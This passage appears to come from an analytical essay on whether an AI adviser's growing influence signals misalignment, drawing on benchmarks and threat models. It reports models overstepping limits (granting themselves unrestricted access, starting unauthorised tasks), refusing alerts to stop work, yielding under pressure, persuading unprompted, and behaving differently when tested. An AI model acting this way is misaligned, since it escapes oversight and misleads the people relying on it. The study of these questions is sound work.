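Models can also leave people less able to manage alone by doing too much for them. In the ImpactBench tests on learning and skills, models avoided the unwanted behaviours only 16.3 per cent of the time. A simulated student asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for her own ideas, but under pressure it supplied the thesis, the outline and an entire essay. The student learned less than she might have, but the model gave her more than she had asked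 for, so this is poor evidence of a hidden aim.

**Seeking influence that the task does not call for.** *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) uses the closest existing standard, defining power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what a task needs. Seven models worked as administrators of a simulated computer system. For example, a model told to create an account that could only read certain files would count as power-seeking if it also gave itself unrestricted access to the whole machine.

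An AI judge flagged 51 of 2,800 completed tasks, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of the flags. The corrected rates ranged from zero to about 5.6 per cent, depending on the model. The judge also flagged every run in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, so the method can detect obvious cases.

However, none of the test's five categories (self-preservation, increased autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and concealment) covers influence over people. To extend the test to the transport ministry, researchers would have to decide how much influence a task requires. An adviser asked for one traffic forecast would clearly exceed its task if it proposed that every project need its approval. But if it noticed a dangerous bridge while making the forecast, most officials would want it to speak up.

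Some researchers instead ask models about power. In a test in *Cortex* (2026), an AI judge rates a model's answers from 1 (clearly rejects power) to 4 (strongest desire for power), where "power" includes influence over people and important decisions. A system that wanted influence could get a low score by denying that it did.

### How common the signs are in ordinary systems

The ImpactBench results suggest that several candidate signs of misalignment are too common in ordinary products to be useful evidence of it. Suppose that 98 per cent of well-behaved systems invite people to continue the conversation. Even if every misaligned system did so too, seeing this behaviour would raise the probability of misalignment only from 5 per cent to 5.1 per cent. This calculation is a rough guide, because the benchmark measured conversations rather than whole systems.

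Claude Opus 5 is a useful example. It avoided the unwanted behaviour in only 51.5 per cent of ImpactBench's psychological tests, which cover matters such as learning, decisions and emotional health. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model, the company assessed its overall alignment risk as very low. Both findings could be right, because a model may encourage people to depend on it without having any hidden goal. (Anthropic was assessing its own product, so its conclusion needs outside confirmation.)

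The benchmark probably overstates how often people meet these behaviours. Human reviewers thought the simulated users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in about 71 per cent of the conversations they checked. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge, although both were also among the ten models tested. The majority rating from outside experts matched the judge's in 83.3 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

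People also disagree about which behaviours support human agency. When Sturgeon and colleagues asked 468 people to rate replies, each person's ratings agreed only weakly with the average of everyone else's. Anthropic's models had the best overall scores but the worst for avoiding value manipulation. The tests for value manipulation involved users with odd values, such as caring more about palindromes than money, and the models often steered them back towards money. Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating their scores as an objective measure of agency or a target to maximise. An inspector who combined the six behaviours into one score would also lose differences between them that might be informative.

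### False alarms and missed systems

A company may reward its AI system for making people rely on it, because the company earns more when customers keep coming back. The system would then behave in the same way as one that wanted influence for its own purposes. Suppose commercial training raised the share of well-behaved advisers that discourage rivals from 4 to 30 per cent. Then 570 well-behaved advisers would discourage rivals, compared with 40 misaligned ones, so observing this behaviour would raise the probability that an adviser is misaligned to only about 6.6 per cent. Officials would still have good reason to object, but the problem would lie in the company's choices, and the company could train the system differently.

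Training can make models more influential. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, and found that even small models became significantly more persuasive in simulated environments. Development choices may also affect how models respond to requests for a relationship. In another set of tests, Sturgeon and colleagues had simulated users ask models to become, for example, a boyfriend or a financial adviser. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90 per cent for maintaining boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 per cent. The researchers suggest that developers may have incentives to stop building models that refuse, but also note that agreeing may be appropriate for a product that people choose as a companion.

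A system can also gain influence without seeking it, as when users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its removal. People sometimes insist that a model decide for them. For one set of tests, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote requests in which users asked a model to make an important life decision and said they would act on its answer. Models typically hesitated, then recommended a course of action. In an ImpactBench conversation about a job offer, GPT-5.6 Terra first helped the user compare the options, but when she demanded a definite answer, it told her to turn the offer down.

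*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) examined whether models would persuade people without being told to. Adjusting a model's internal activity to give it certain personality traits did not reliably make unprompted persuasion more common, but further training on examples of those traits did. Training a model on persuasion about harmless subjects could also make it more inclined to persuade people about controversial and harmful ones. A developer might therefore unintentionally produce a system that tries to change people's minds, even if the system has no plan for the influence it gains.

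Other suspicious actions have mundane explanations too. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of power-seeking in SysAdmin partly because it started on future tasks without permission, guessing what they involved from their names. Azarm and colleagues attribute this to hallucination. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to obey 60 to 70 per cent of security alerts telling it to abandon its work, saying they might come from an impostor. Azarm and colleagues counted these refusals separately from power-seeking. In Anthropic's internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5, fewer than 0.01 per cent of responses involved attempts to get round restrictions or gain improper access to a service. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish users' tasks and had no independent goal.

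Inspectors could also miss influence that is spread across many copies of one model. Suppose that 100 local councils each have a human adviser who typically overestimates or underestimates the benefits of new roads by 5 per cent. If the advisers' errors are independent, most will cancel out, leaving the national average off by about 0.5 per cent (5/√100). But if all the councils use the same AI model and it overestimates the benefits by 5 per cent, the average will also be 5 per cent too high. A council could not easily notice such a small bias in its own projects, and no single conversation would look suspicious. An inspector would have to combine records from many councils and compare the estimated benefits with the actual ones.

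This could happen even if the copies did not communicate or want anything. But if a system did want influence, a large user base would give it many opportunities. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post about future AI systems far more capable than people, points out that a leading AI company's models can reach almost a billion people through chat.

Finally, a misaligned system might recognise a test and avoid the behaviour inspectors were looking for. In the earlier example, 40 of the 100 misaligned advisers showed the rarer behaviour. If half of those 40 avoided it during tests, finding it would raise the probability of misalignment to about 21 per cent instead of 34. If misaligned advisers showed it no more often than well-behaved ones, finding it would not raise the probability at all.

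Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The increase was mainly in cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, so it does not show that the model was hiding a desire for influence. But the finding gives inspectors a reason to compare their test results with records of ordinary use.

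### Measuring what a failure would cost

An AI system's influence is worth tracking even if it is weak evidence of the system's motives, because it affects how much damage a failure could do. An insurer needs to know what a building is worth whether or not anyone plans to burn it down. Similarly, a ministry can measure its *exposure* to an adviser, meaning how much it could lose if the adviser failed, without knowing whether the adviser is likely to turn against it.

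Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists three conditions under which a misaligned system could cause catastrophe: people rely heavily on the system, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has at least a moderate ability to pursue goals by itself and conceal what it is doing. Reliance is therefore part of what would make a misaligned system dangerous, but it does not show that a system is misaligned.

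Suppose an adviser saves the transport ministry £10 million a year but has a 5 per cent chance each year of failing seriously. If a failure would cost £80 million, the expected cost is £4 million a year and the adviser is worth having. If the ministry comes to rely on the adviser so heavily that a failure would cost £250 million, the expected cost rises to £12.5 million a year, more than the adviser saves. The ministry would then have good reason to rebuild its own skills or reduce the adviser's authority, even though the adviser is no more likely to fail than before.

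The cause of the failure does not affect this calculation. The adviser might be misaligned or faulty, criminals might take control of it, or its supplier might go bankrupt. In this limited sense, growing influence can be a warning sign whatever the AI wants. The ministry would still have to estimate the chance of failure from other evidence, such as the adviser's record and tests of its behaviour.

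Dependence is also only one part of the ministry's exposure. It covers what the ministry would lose if the adviser stopped working, but not what could happen if the adviser kept working and gave bad advice. A ministry with a rival product already installed might lose very little by switching the adviser off. But if its minister signed whatever the adviser recommended, a change in the adviser's behaviour could do serious damage before anyone thought to switch. Planting faulty recommendations would show how much bad advice the minister lets through.

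### Institutions and rival advisers

Sceptics doubt that AI influence will keep growing unchecked. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for treating society as largely passive. He argues that they describe many feedback loops that worsen the danger but neglect those that would limit it. For example, people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, as film and television writers did when their union campaigned for rules on the use of AI. Legal and political systems may also adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely. Individuals may resist influence that they feel threatens their freedom, a response psychologists call *reactance*.

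These are plausible checks, and the accounts he criticises would be stronger if they included them. But Jedlička also describes processes that could increase dependence. Early choices can become hard to reverse once organisations build their routines around them, and people whose livelihoods depend on AI might form an "AI-loyalist" bloc that defends its expansion. His historical examples are also mixed. He accepts that the Luddites' attacks on textile machinery in the 1810s often had only short-lived direct effects, and those workers could at least see the machines that threatened their jobs. Officials are less likely to organise against a gradual change in the options that reach their minister, unless someone measures it.

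*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* discusses a similar objection, that there is "mostly an efficient market for power" in which people notice new tactics and adapt, so nobody gains control easily. The post replies that some political leaders have taken over whole countries, often during crises, and that a sufficiently capable AI could support many human allies and concentrate on those who made progress. Its historical cases show that institutions sometimes fail, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI could reliably cause such a failure, because most people with similar ambitions did not succeed.

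A commenter on the post suggests that if AI makes persuasion easier for everyone, more people will compete for power, which could spread it more evenly. Another replies that the few who control the most expensive AI systems might gain most of it. Who is right depends partly on whether rival systems are independent. If the ministry asks three AI advisers about a motorway and all three learned from the same flawed traffic studies, their agreement adds little evidence. The ministry could check for this by giving them questions with known answers and counting how often they make the same mistake.
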